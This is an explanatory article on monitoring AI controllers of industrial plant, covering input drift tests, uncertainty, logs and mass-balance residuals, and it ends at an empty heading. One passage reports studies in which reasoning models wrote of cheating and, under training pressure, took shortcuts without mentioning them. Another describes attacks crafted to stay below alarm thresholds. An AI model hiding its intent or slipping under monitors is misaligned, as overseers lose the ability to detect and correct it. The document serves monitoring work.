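# Monitoring AI-controlled physical processes: watching the plant as well as the model

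## How AI systems control physical plant, and where they can be monitored

Gas plants, refineries, water networks and data centres run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure levels, temperatures, pressures and flows, and controllers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep those quantities near their targets. Engineers call this hardware and software operational technology, and they call the equipment and process it controls the plant. For most of its history, this automation followed rules and formulas that engineers wrote by hand. In the 2020s, some companies began giving part of this work to AI controllers, which are learned models or AI agents whose outputs change targets or equipment states in a plant.

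A faulty AI controller can do physical damage, so someone has to monitor the model, the physical process it controls, or both. Model-level monitoring uses the AI system's inputs, internal computations, outputs and logs. It can show, for instance, that the inputs no longer resemble the model's training data. Process-level monitoring uses measurements of the plant and the physical relations those measurements should obey, such as the rule that water entering a tank must either stay in it or leave.

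### A tank and its control loop

Consider a water tank with a cross-section of 20 square metres and a height of 5 metres. The level stands at 3.0 metres, so the tank holds 60 cubic metres. A meter on the outlet shows 0.020 cubic metres (20 litres) leaving every second. An AI controller sets the inflow, and it has set 0.030. The surplus of 0.010 cubic metres a second spreads over the 20 square metres of the tank, and the level rises:

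(0.030 − 0.020) / 20 = 0.0005 metres a second = 3 centimetres a minute

These numbers don't indicate a fault, because an operator might well want the tank to fill overnight, when electricity for the pumps is cheap, and empty during the morning peak.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a general control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with a target and computes a command. The command goes to an actuator, a device that acts on the process, such as a valve, pump or heater. An AI controller usually adds one more step to this loop.

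The tank's control loop begins at a level sensor, which converts the water's depth into an electrical signal. The plant network carries the reading to the computer running the AI controller. The AI controller combines it with other inputs, perhaps the metered outflow and a forecast of demand, and computes a setpoint, the target value that a lower-level controller tries to hold. Here the setpoint is an inflow of 0.030 cubic metres a second. A local controller beside the tank compares this target with the reading from a flow meter on the inlet and adjusts the inlet valve until the two match. As the water level changes, the sensor measures it again and the loop repeats.

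The system has two loops, one inside the other. The local controller corrects the valve continually, while the AI controller changes the target less often. According to NIST, cycle times in such nested loops run from milliseconds to minutes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at the slow end, a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, where an AI controller issues new commands every 180 seconds. At that pace, the level in the tank would rise 9 centimetres between the AI controller's outputs, with only the local controller at work in the meantime.

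### The layers of a control system

Plants contain hundreds or thousands of such loops, which engineers arrange in layers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators according to a stored program. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the local controllers of a single site, such as a refinery, by sending them setpoints and collecting their data. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does similar work for equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a water network. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

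The most basic task in this hierarchy is holding a variable at its setpoint, which engineers call regulatory control. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers still dominate this task. A PID controller computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. It does not learn, but there is little reason to replace a well-tuned one.

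AI controllers therefore tend to sit higher up in the automation architecture. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement sold by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. The writers work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC. The AI model runs on a separate computer, the Control AI Station, at what they call level 2.5/3, roughly between the control-room systems and the systems that manage the site's operations. It exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a family of standard industrial protocols. In a design like this, the AI controller isn't wired directly to the tank, but gets its readings from the DCS and sends its commands back to the DCS.

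### What each kind of monitoring observes

The table follows the loop around the tank and marks what a monitor of each kind can observe at each point.

| Point on the loop | In the tank | Model-level monitoring | Process-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Level sensor, inlet and outlet flow meters | Only the readings that reach the AI controller | All readings, including those of instruments the AI controller does not use |
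| Network | Link between the instruments and the AI controller | Value and arrival time of each input | Readings taken before they enter the link |
| AI controller | Calculation of the inflow | Inputs, outputs, uncertainty and logs | Nothing |
| Setpoint | 0.030 cubic metres a second | The value sent | The target to hold against the measured inflow |
| Local controller | Flow controller at the inlet | Nothing, unless its state is also an input | Its command to the valve |
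| Actuator | Inlet valve | Nothing, unless its position is also an input | Valve position and measured inflow |
| Process | Water in the tank | Nothing directly | Level, and whether its change fits the flows |

The level reading belongs in both columns because it is both an input to the model and a measurement of the plant. The two kinds of monitoring differ in what they compare it with. A model-level monitor can check whether 3.0 metres is a usual value for that input, while a process-level monitor can check whether a rise from 3.00 to 3.03 metres in one minute agrees with the inflow and outflow.

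Both kinds rely entirely on instrument readings to track the water, and there may be too few instruments. The heat stores in the Darmstadt network have three temperature sensors each, at the bottom, middle and top. Hot water settles in layers above cold, and Lademann and colleagues write that these readings are too few to work out accurately how much heat a store contains. This limits the AI controller and any monitor that relies on the same sensors.

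In the Darmstadt system, a process-level monitor could use data about the plant that the AI controller doesn't receive. The factory meters the gas and electricity that its heating equipment uses and the heat that each unit produces. The engineers left these readings out of the controller's inputs, which made the test resemble an ordinary industrial site with fewer meters.

### Advice, setpoints and direct actuation

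The authority that the operating company gives an AI determines how much of the control loop stands between the AI's output and the equipment. At the lowest level, the AI recommends actions and a human operator decides whether to take them. With supervisory authority, it writes setpoints that local controllers carry out. With direct actuation, it commands the valve position or pump speed itself. A system that only advises is not strictly an AI controller, but the same model can become one as soon as somebody connects its output to the control system.

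Evonik Oxeno, the four-carbon hydrocarbon business of the German chemical company Evonik, uses AI models to recommend operating conditions at plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is the distillation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of molecules so similar that separating them takes a great deal of energy. Operators traditionally run such distillation columns with a safety margin on product quality, which uses extra steam. Evonik first simulated more than a million operating scenarios with conventional physical models, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Evonik says historical data would not have been enough, because a plant operates in only a small part of its possible states. The recommendations appear on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision.

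Evonik reports that specific steam consumption fell by about 6% in the first applications and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. Chemical Processing, a trade publication, traces the steam figure to an October 2026 paper by Evonik researchers, which found that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the plant in the same period could account for some of the drop. The model's log contains its recommendations, but only the plant's own records can show which ones an operator carried out. Evonik is also developing an automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, which would turn the model's advice into control without any change in the model.

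Much of what vendors call industrial AI gives advice and does not control equipment. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* argues that AI agents at present mostly route work, gather data and recommend actions. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa solutions architect said that generative AI can produce recommendations from operating data, "though not yet for closed-loop control". The systems that Yokogawa runs in closed loop, where the program's output controls the plant without a person in between, use reinforcement learning. In this method a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which earn the most reward.

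The Darmstadt heating network is a well-documented case of supervisory authority. The reinforcement-learning agent switches two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store on or off and chooses among preset operating levels. Its commands override the rule-based supervisory program on the PLC, while local control of pumps, valves and temperatures stays active. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer store leaves a permitted range (45 to 85 °C when the factory is in production), the rule-based program takes over again until the temperature returns to that range.

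In a 90-day simulation, the agent had a lower operating cost than the rule-based program, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. Over three days on the real network, its cost was slightly higher, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. It also did worse at keeping the supply warm enough, with a score of 3.5 kelvin for shortfall below the target temperature, against 1.1 for the rule-based program. This is weak evidence for ranking the two methods, because the test lasted three days at one research site and each controller started under different conditions. It is better evidence that success in a simulator does not show how a controller will behave on the plant, even though the engineers had calibrated this simulator with measurements from the real system.

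The clearest case of direct actuation is at the Yokkaichi plant in Japan, where the company now called ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. PID control and more advanced conventional methods had not been able to do this. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, the companies trained an agent on a simulator. Operators then spent six months reviewing its proposals and typing the valve settings they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), before the companies let the agent set the valves directly. In January and February 2022 the agent ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover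 or off-specification product, and it has now been in routine use for more than four years. ENEOS says the agent uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

ENEOS kept its existing alarms and interlocks (automatic rules that block or force an action under set conditions), put rule-based limits around the agent and let operators switch it off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls operators phoning during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The trial ended without trouble, so these unfamiliar movements were not a sign of a fault. Operators could have judged little from the valve commands alone, and the level in the column was the better guide.

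Even here, control is "direct" only in a limited sense, because the commands still pass through the DCS. Vendors also use the terms loosely. Yokogawa claims a world first for AI that changes the manipulated variables, which at Yokkaichi are the two valves, while Donepudi and colleagues write of "setpoint adjustments" at the same column. A monitoring design must specify which of these the AI writes. If it writes a setpoint, a local controller will act to correct a sticking valve, and the measured flow may reach its target despite the fault. No inner loop makes that correction if the AI writes the valve position.

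The same ambiguity affects the largest recent deployment. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses an amine solution to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam to regenerate the solution. Yokogawa states that the agents "directly and autonomously control and optimize" the operation but does not specify whether they write setpoints or valve positions, so Fadhili could belong at either of the two higher degrees of authority.

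Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated them. It then extended their control section by section, in three phases, until they ran the unit's core process. It connected the agents to the plant's existing DCS, a Yokogawa product called CENTUM VP, to use the safety functions already there. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account, reports that the safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact. Yokogawa's initial results show that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by around 5%, but a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

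These are the supplier's own early figures, and they measure efficiency. They do not show how often an agent reached a limit or an interlock had to act, which would be more useful for judging oversight. Yokogawa also reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but gives no number. This decrease benefits operators but makes monitoring harder, because people who seldom adjust a process have fewer chances to notice that it is behaving oddly, so monitoring has to rely more on instruments.

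In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control-room platform with more than one degree of authority. Honeywell says it makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The live proof of concept ran at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, a year after Indian Chemical News' *Borouge, Honeywell collaborate for AI-powered autonomous operations* (2025) reported the start of the collaboration. Honeywell's announcement does not list the actions the software may take without approval. It mentions potential gains in efficiency and reliability at Ruwais but no measured savings, and Borouge is still assessing whether to use the technology at more of its sites.

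Honeywell's only performance figure is that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. The figure comes from "multiple pilots", and probably not from Borouge. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives the same figure for trials of Operations Assistant, a feature of the platform that uses language models to advise operators, at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. In the tank, 5 to 10 minutes is 15 to 30 centimetres of water, which is useful warning if somebody acts on it. On a platform that can both advise and act, the log also has to record who or what issued each command. Otherwise, an engineer who finds the inlet valve open too far cannot tell whether the software opened it or an operator did on its advice.

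## Monitoring the model: inputs, outputs, uncertainty and logs

Model-level monitoring costs little, because its data are already on a computer. The harder part is knowing what an alarm is evidence of.

### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and danger to the plant

An alarm might mean that the input is unusual, that the output is wrong or that the plant is in danger. At the tank, each of these can be true without the others. People discussing AI monitoring often treat these as the same thing because they assume that a model does well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones.

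Suppose a maintenance crew closes the outlet. The outflow meter reads zero, a value that never appears in the controller's training data, so any reasonable test for unusual inputs will flag it. But the controller correctly sets the inflow to zero as well, and the level stays at a safe 3.0 metres.

Now suppose the outlet is open again. The level is 3.0 metres and the outflow is 0.020 cubic metres a second, a combination that occurs thousands of times in the training data. The operator wants a steady level, but the controller keeps commanding an inflow of 0.040. The inlet can deliver 0.050, so the command is within its permitted range. The level rises 6 centimetres a minute, and the tank overflows after about 33 minutes. If the training data contain no level above 4.0 metres, a test for unusual inputs will respond after about 17 minutes, halfway to the overflow.

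Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a controller helps to generate its own future inputs, since every action changes the state it receives next. The test for unusual inputs therefore responds late, because an unusual input can be the result of an earlier bad action.

An output can also be wrong without endangering anything. A controller that fills the tank at the most expensive hour of the day wastes money, but the level may never leave its normal range. Judging an output wrong requires a standard for the right one. For an image classifier, that standard is the image's true label. A controller rarely has such a definite standard, because several inflows may be acceptable at the same moment and nobody observes what the alternatives would have done.

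### Checks on the inputs

Drift is a change over time in a model's input data, or in the relation between its inputs and the right output. One test for a sustained change in the inputs is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Mittag and colleagues give it in this form:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

Here e_t is the latest value, v is the average in normal operation and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. The sum g grows while values stay above v + k, and shrinks towards zero when they fall below it.

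For example, an outflow might average 20 litres a second, with an allowance of 1 and an alarm threshold of 6. Successive readings of 21, 23, 22, 23 and 24 give sums of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the fifth reading sets off the alarm. A single reading of 24 followed by a return to 20 gives sums of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which do not set off the alarm. This version detects only increases, and a second sum with the signs reversed would detect decreases.

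The alarm is evidence that the metered outflow has risen and stayed high. New customers, a heat wave, a leak downstream or a meter that reads too high could each explain it. The test also misses changes in which output is right. For example, if the electricity supplier moves its cheap hours from night to midday, the best time to fill the tank changes. If the tariff is not one of the model's inputs, the levels and flows may still look the same as before.

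CUSUM follows one quantity over many readings. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score can rate a single input, made up of several quantities, by how unlike the training data it is. A classic example is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

The vector x holds the current inputs, and μ holds their averages in the training data. The matrix Σ describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The term λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable.

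Suppose the outflow and the demand forecast normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the score is about 2.4 (ignoring the correction). If the outflow is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the forecast is 1.5 below, the score is 45, although neither value is unusual by itself. The high score is evidence that this combination was rare in the training data. A faulty meter, a poor forecast or a burst main could produce it.

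Another OOD score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Engineers train the network on normal data and treat a large error as a sign of an unusual input. But Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well too.

Any such score needs an alarm threshold, often a high percentile of the scores from normal operation. The controller in the Darmstadt heating network acts every 180 seconds, so it makes 480 decisions a day. A threshold at the 99th percentile would give about five alarms a day even when nothing was wrong.

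Some input checks need no statistics. A latency check, for example, compares each reading's timestamp with the current time. If the tank's level is changing at its original rate of 3 centimetres a minute, a reading that is five minutes old is wrong by 15 centimetres, even though its value looks normal. A late reading is direct evidence of a communication or computing fault, provided the clocks agree.

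A version check compares digital fingerprints of the running model and its settings with those of the approved versions. A mismatch shows that the model or its settings have changed. The check cannot detect problems that were already in the approved model.

### Uncertainty, actions and prediction errors

Engineers can estimate a model's uncertainty by training several versions of it, each on a different random sample of the same data, and measuring how far their answers differ. For M models with answers ŝ₁ to ŝ_M and average s̄, the disagreement is:

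z = (1/M) Σ (ŝ_m − s̄)²

If five models output inflows of 29, 30, 30, 31 and 30 litres a second, their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.4. If they output 18, 26, 30, 35 and 41, the average is still 30 but the disagreement is 61.2. The larger figure is evidence that the training data did not determine the answer, but the average may still be right, so the figure is not a probability of error. Low disagreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

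A less demanding test works for models that generate their actions partly at random. Engineers run the model several times on the same input and compare the results. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on robots, lists this resampling among several ways to measure uncertainty in actions. It also describes monitors that predict the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

Bounds and rate limits are simpler. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026) argues that a breach of a known equipment limit, an unusually large change between samples and disagreement with a learned model each support a different conclusion. If the tank's controller requests 0.060 cubic metres a second from an inlet that can deliver only 0.050, the inlet cannot carry out the command. A jump from 0.010 to 0.045 in one step is possible but abrupt, and might be a malfunction or the right response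 to a sudden rise in demand. If software trims a command to fit the limit, the log should keep the original, because the trimmed value will look normal.

A monitor can also track how often the controller chooses each action. Suppose requests for the maximum inflow rise from 2% of decisions to 15%. If the inputs have changed, the new actions may be a sensible response. If the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, the software is the more likely cause, because a fixed model with no memory or randomness gives the same output for the same input. The unfamiliar valve movements at Yokkaichi were a harmless change of this kind.

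Engineers can compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. If the controller forecasts an average outflow of 0.022 cubic metres a second for the next hour and the meter records 0.027, the error amounts to 18 cubic metres of water, or 90 centimetres of level. Unless the meter is at fault, this is direct evidence that the forecast was wrong. However, the evidence is available only after the hour ends, and a bad forecast doesn't always lead to a bad action.

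Prediction error can also show when an action doesn't have its expected effect. A learned dynamics model predicts the plant's next state from its present state and the action. For example, it might predict that an inflow surplus of 0.010 will raise the level 9 centimetres in 180 seconds. If the measured rise is only 2 centimetres, the model is inaccurate, a reading is false or the plant has changed. This test is close to process-level monitoring, which makes the same check with a physical balance equation instead of a learned model.

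### How well OOD scores predict errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested the assumption that unusual inputs are a good proxy for wrong outputs. They used image classifiers of two designs, each trained on three standard collections of small images. For unusual inputs, they added pictures of objects the classifiers had not been trained to recognise, altered the brightness or sharpness of ordinary pictures, and applied adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. This gave 54 test scenarios.

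Because they knew which images were unusual, the researchers could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The median share was below 93% even in the most favourable case, objects from unknown categories. The detector missed the other errors because they occurred on ordinary images. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a brightness change lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the classifier was still right on more than 80% of the images.

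The 93% figure probably overstates how well OOD detection would protect a plant. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 7% of familiar images and every unfamiliar one. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 10,700 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of them, or 93%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, it makes 800 errors, and the same detector catches 100, or 12.5%. The second mix is closer to what an AI controller receives in steady operation, when most inputs are familiar. The error rates are invented, but in general the detector catches a smaller share of errors when unfamiliar inputs are rarer.

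Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real detectors by how well each found unusual images and by how well each found the model's errors, and the two rankings differed. A buyer who picks a monitor by its OOD score could therefore choose one that is worse at catching errors. The researchers recommend testing directly whether a monitor rejects wrong outputs. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, where the model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct.

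A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), adds a third category, the operating conditions engineers designed the system for. The researchers applied the scheme to a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. They found that only about 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images fell within the specified range of aircraft positions and angles. Until they removed the others, an image could resemble the training data and still be outside the intended operating conditions.

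Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by the share of wrong outputs it stops, the share it misses and the share of correct outputs it rejects. The same measures would work for a monitor for an AI controller if engineers could agree on which of the controller's actions were wrong.

### Tests on learned controllers

In one of the more informative recent tests on a learned controller, Mittag and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to land a simulated spacecraft, using eight state variables and four engine commands. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then tried them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each.

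The table gives the best detector's result for each fault, with a rough equivalent at the tank. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a moment after the fault higher than a moment from the same stretch of a fault-free run. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Fault in the simulator | Rough equivalent at the tank | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
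| Random noise in readings | Noisy level sensor | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings drop to zero | Intermittent loss of signal | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Software mixes up the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Readings jump to a new range | Density estimate | 0.997 |
| Delayed readings | Slow network | Learned dynamics model | 0.697 |
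| Stuck actuator | Inlet valve stops responding | Density estimate | 0.919 |
| Every movement larger than normal | Level changes too fast for the flows | Learned dynamics model | 0.927 |
| Movement larger after one command only | Level changes too fast at one inflow setting | Learned dynamics model | 0.636 |
| Movement grows gradually | Slow wear in the equipment | Learned dynamics model | 0.869 |

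Time-series features are statistics such as the average and slope over a recent window, and a density estimate measures how common a reading was in the normal data. Delayed readings are hard to detect because each value is normal but arrives late. A latency check could catch this fault with very little computation.

These results come from the detector that did best on each fault, chosen after the test. An engineer has to choose a detector beforehand, and the best one overall, the learned dynamics model, averaged 0.874. CUSUM averaged 0.495, which is chance level, although the designers had expected it to suit gradual changes. That result comes from one configuration in one simulator, so CUSUM may still be useful on a plant.

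A high AUROC also doesn't show that a detector finds wrong actions. For the first five faults in the table, the researchers recorded a normal run and altered the recording afterwards. The controller never received the faulty readings, so they couldn't have affected its actions. The 0.999 for sensor noise measures how well a detector recognises noise. The other four faults acted during the run and changed what happened next, but detectors were still scored on identifying whether a fault was present, regardless of how well the controller handled it.

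Test results also depend on which fault-free data researchers use for comparison. Conventional tests compare the later, faulty part of a run with its earlier, normal part. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a check in which the later part of a fault-free run was labelled "faulty". Eight of 15 detectors could still tell the two parts apart, because their scores changed over the run even without a fault. Plant data also change without a fault, for example during start-up and over the daily cycle of demand. A detector that separates a faulty afternoon from a normal morning may therefore be responding only to the time of day.

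Work on robots comes closer to testing for wrong outputs, because a robot either completes its task or fails. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared OOD-type scores on successful and failed runs. When the detectors had little training data, the strongest score ranked first in 7 of 12 comparisons and in the top three in 9, so no score was reliably the best. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two signals: several unusual observations in a row and high uncertainty about the next action. It looks for a series of unusual observations because a robot may recover from one, while a series lets errors build up.

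*SentryVLA* (2026) describes how to check whether an uncertainty score is useful, for example by measuring whether failed runs tend to score higher than successful ones. This check is difficult to apply to a gas plant because it needs many failures, which are acceptable in laboratory robot tests but not in a working plant. The failures therefore have to come from a simulator or from rare incidents, and the Darmstadt trial showed how far a calibrated simulator can differ from the real plant.

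### Logs and written reasoning

To reconstruct a decision at the tank, an engineer needs the inputs and their times, the model version, the original output, any limit that changed that output, and the person or program that approved the decision. A complete log is good evidence of what the AI received and sent, but it does not show whether the decision was right. The engineer can also use the log to rerun the model on the same inputs and see whether it gives the same answer.

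AI agents built on language models can also leave a useful written record of their reasoning, unlike the reinforcement-learning controllers at Yokkaichi and Darmstadt, which produce only commands. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often write plainly in their reasoning that they intend to cheat on a task, and that a second model reading the text can flag it. OpenAI also found that penalising such thoughts in training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

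Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a similar result from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Shortcut-related wording fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the training process, shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

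A company that buys a language-model agent for its plant may not know whether the supplier's training rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning. A stated plan to bypass a limit is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

### What practitioners monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report numbered AI 800-4, collects the views of people who monitor such systems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The report concentrates on generative AI but describes the concepts as relevant to other machine learning.

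It sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and covers most of the tests above. Operational monitoring checks whether the system's infrastructure provides consistent service, including its latency. Human factors monitoring covers the quality of the system's interaction with people, and security monitoring covers its exposure to attack and misuse. Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring tracks broad effects on human wellbeing.

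Participants had trouble with several basics. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Others wanted to know how to establish a baseline of normal performance and how large a deviation should lead to action. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, one of the first difficulties is detecting changes in data after deployment, and the correct answers needed to check a model often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

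Another participant asked how monitoring for drift should work when monitoring leads quickly to intervention. Each time an operator overrides the tank's controller, the level follows a path the controller would not have produced. A drift test on the following hours measures the operator's behaviour along with the model's.

Logging is also harder when a system runs on many computers. Rao and colleagues cite work on large systems of AI agents in which communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Several agents control the gas unit at Fadhili. If two of their clocks differ by a minute, an engineer may be unable to tell which agent acted first.

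The report covers only the AI system and its "immediate interacting components", and excludes topics such as economic trends and the spread of AI through society. An inlet valve that an AI controls could arguably be one of those components. But operational monitoring covers computing infrastructure rather than operational technology, and none of the six definitions mentions physical equipment.

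## Monitoring the process: physical balances, residuals and invariants

Plants had alarms on physical measurements long before any had an AI controller. The simplest, the limit alarm, sounds when a reading crosses a fixed value. It is still useful, but it detects some faults late and misses others. More elaborate methods compare several measurements, using either the physics of the plant or patterns in its past data.

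### Limit alarms

Suppose the tank has a high-level alarm at 4.5 metres. If the level starts at 3.0 metres and rises at its original 3 centimetres a minute, the alarm sounds after 50 minutes, about 17 minutes before the tank overflows. It sounds whether the cause is a bad decision by the AI controller or a stuck inlet valve, because both raise the level.

Engineers could gain time by setting the alarm lower. At 4.0 metres it would sound after 33 minutes. But if operators normally fill the tank to 4.2 metres overnight, it would also sound every night, and they would soon learn to ignore it.

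Suppose the level gauge freezes at 3.0 metres while the water keeps rising. The reading stays in the middle of its normal range, so the limit alarm never sounds. A rate-of-change alarm doesn't sound either, because the reading doesn't change. The tank overflows after about 67 minutes.

### Residuals from a mass balance

The flow meters still work, and they show 10 litres more entering the tank every second than leaving it. That water has to raise the level, by an amount that anyone can calculate:

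predicted change = (inflow − outflow) × time / cross-section

Here that is the familiar 3 centimetres a minute. The residual is the measured change minus the predicted change:

r = measured change − predicted change

With a working gauge, r stays close to zero whether the tank is filling or emptying. With the frozen gauge, r is 0 − 3 = −3 centimetres every minute.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) applies the same balance to a tank in a room-sized water-treatment testbed. The paper divides this kind of monitoring into two steps. A model of the plant predicts the next measurement, and a statistical test then determines whether the residual is large enough for an alarm. Much of the research, reviewed in *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina et al., 2018), comes from computer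 security and aims to detect attackers who falsify readings or commands, but the same arithmetic applies when the cause is a broken gauge.

A residual shows that the instrument readings are inconsistent, but it doesn't identify the faulty instrument. A leak of 10 litres a second below the tank's waterline would also produce a residual of −3 centimetres a minute, even with an accurate gauge. So would an inlet meter that reads 10 litres a second too high. An engineer who sees the alarm has to check the gauge, the meter and the tank.

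A residual of zero doesn't show that the controller is behaving well. If the AI controller overfills the tank and every instrument works, the water goes where the balance predicts and the residual stays at zero. The limit alarm detects the overfilling, which is one reason to keep it.

The same subtraction works for other conserved quantities. In a boiler, for example, the energy in the gas should equal the heat delivered plus the losses. At Darmstadt, a monitor could calculate this residual from the gas and heat meters that the AI controller doesn't use.

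### The cumulative-sum test

Real residuals are never exactly zero, because water ripples and meters are slightly inaccurate. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which engineers also use on a model's inputs, can allow for this noise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. A rise in demand can trigger a test on the outflow alone, but it doesn't trigger this one as long as the level changes to match. The absolute value makes the test respond to errors in both directions.

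For the frozen gauge, take k = 1 centimetre and h = 5 centimetres:

| Minute | True level (m) | Gauge (m) | Residual (cm) | S (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 3.00 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 3.00 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 3.00 | −3 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the third minute, more than an hour before the overflow, even though the reading has stayed within its normal range.

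The allowance k should be a little larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back to zero. If ripples and meter noise produce an average residual of 0.5 centimetres a minute, k = 1 lowers S by half a centimetre in a typical minute. However, the test then misses small faults. With no noise, a leak that lowers the level by less than 1 centimetre a minute never sets off the alarm. In this tank, 1 centimetre a minute is 3.3 litres a second, or 12 cubic metres an hour.

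Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. With h = 5, a single bad reading causes an alarm only if its residual exceeds 6 centimetres. A steady residual of size r causes an alarm after about h / (r − k) minutes, which is 2.5 minutes for the frozen gauge. Doubling h to 10 would delay that alarm to the sixth minute, which is still in good time. The threshold can be higher for a tank whose level changes more slowly or that has more headroom.

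In practice, engineers choose h by running the test on fault-free data and counting the alarms. Urbina and colleagues recommend reporting the average time between false alarms instead of a false-alarm percentage, whose meaning depends on how often the test makes a decision.

Most of the earlier detectors they reviewed used a simpler test that checks each residual by itself against a threshold. They compared this test with the cumulative one in several experiments. In one, they made an acid pump ignore commands to switch off while it reported that it was off. Only the cumulative test detected this. In another, an attacker who knew the detector made the reported level climb more slowly than the real one, always staying just below the alarm threshold. The simple test allowed enough deviation for a large spill, except at thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test prevented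 a spill with a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

This is good evidence for adding residuals up, but one false alarm every 170 minutes is still more than eight a day from a single tank. The fault-free recording was only eight hours long, so the estimate is based on about three alarms. A plant with hundreds of loops would need much higher thresholds, or rules that combine alarms before alerting anyone.

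### State observers

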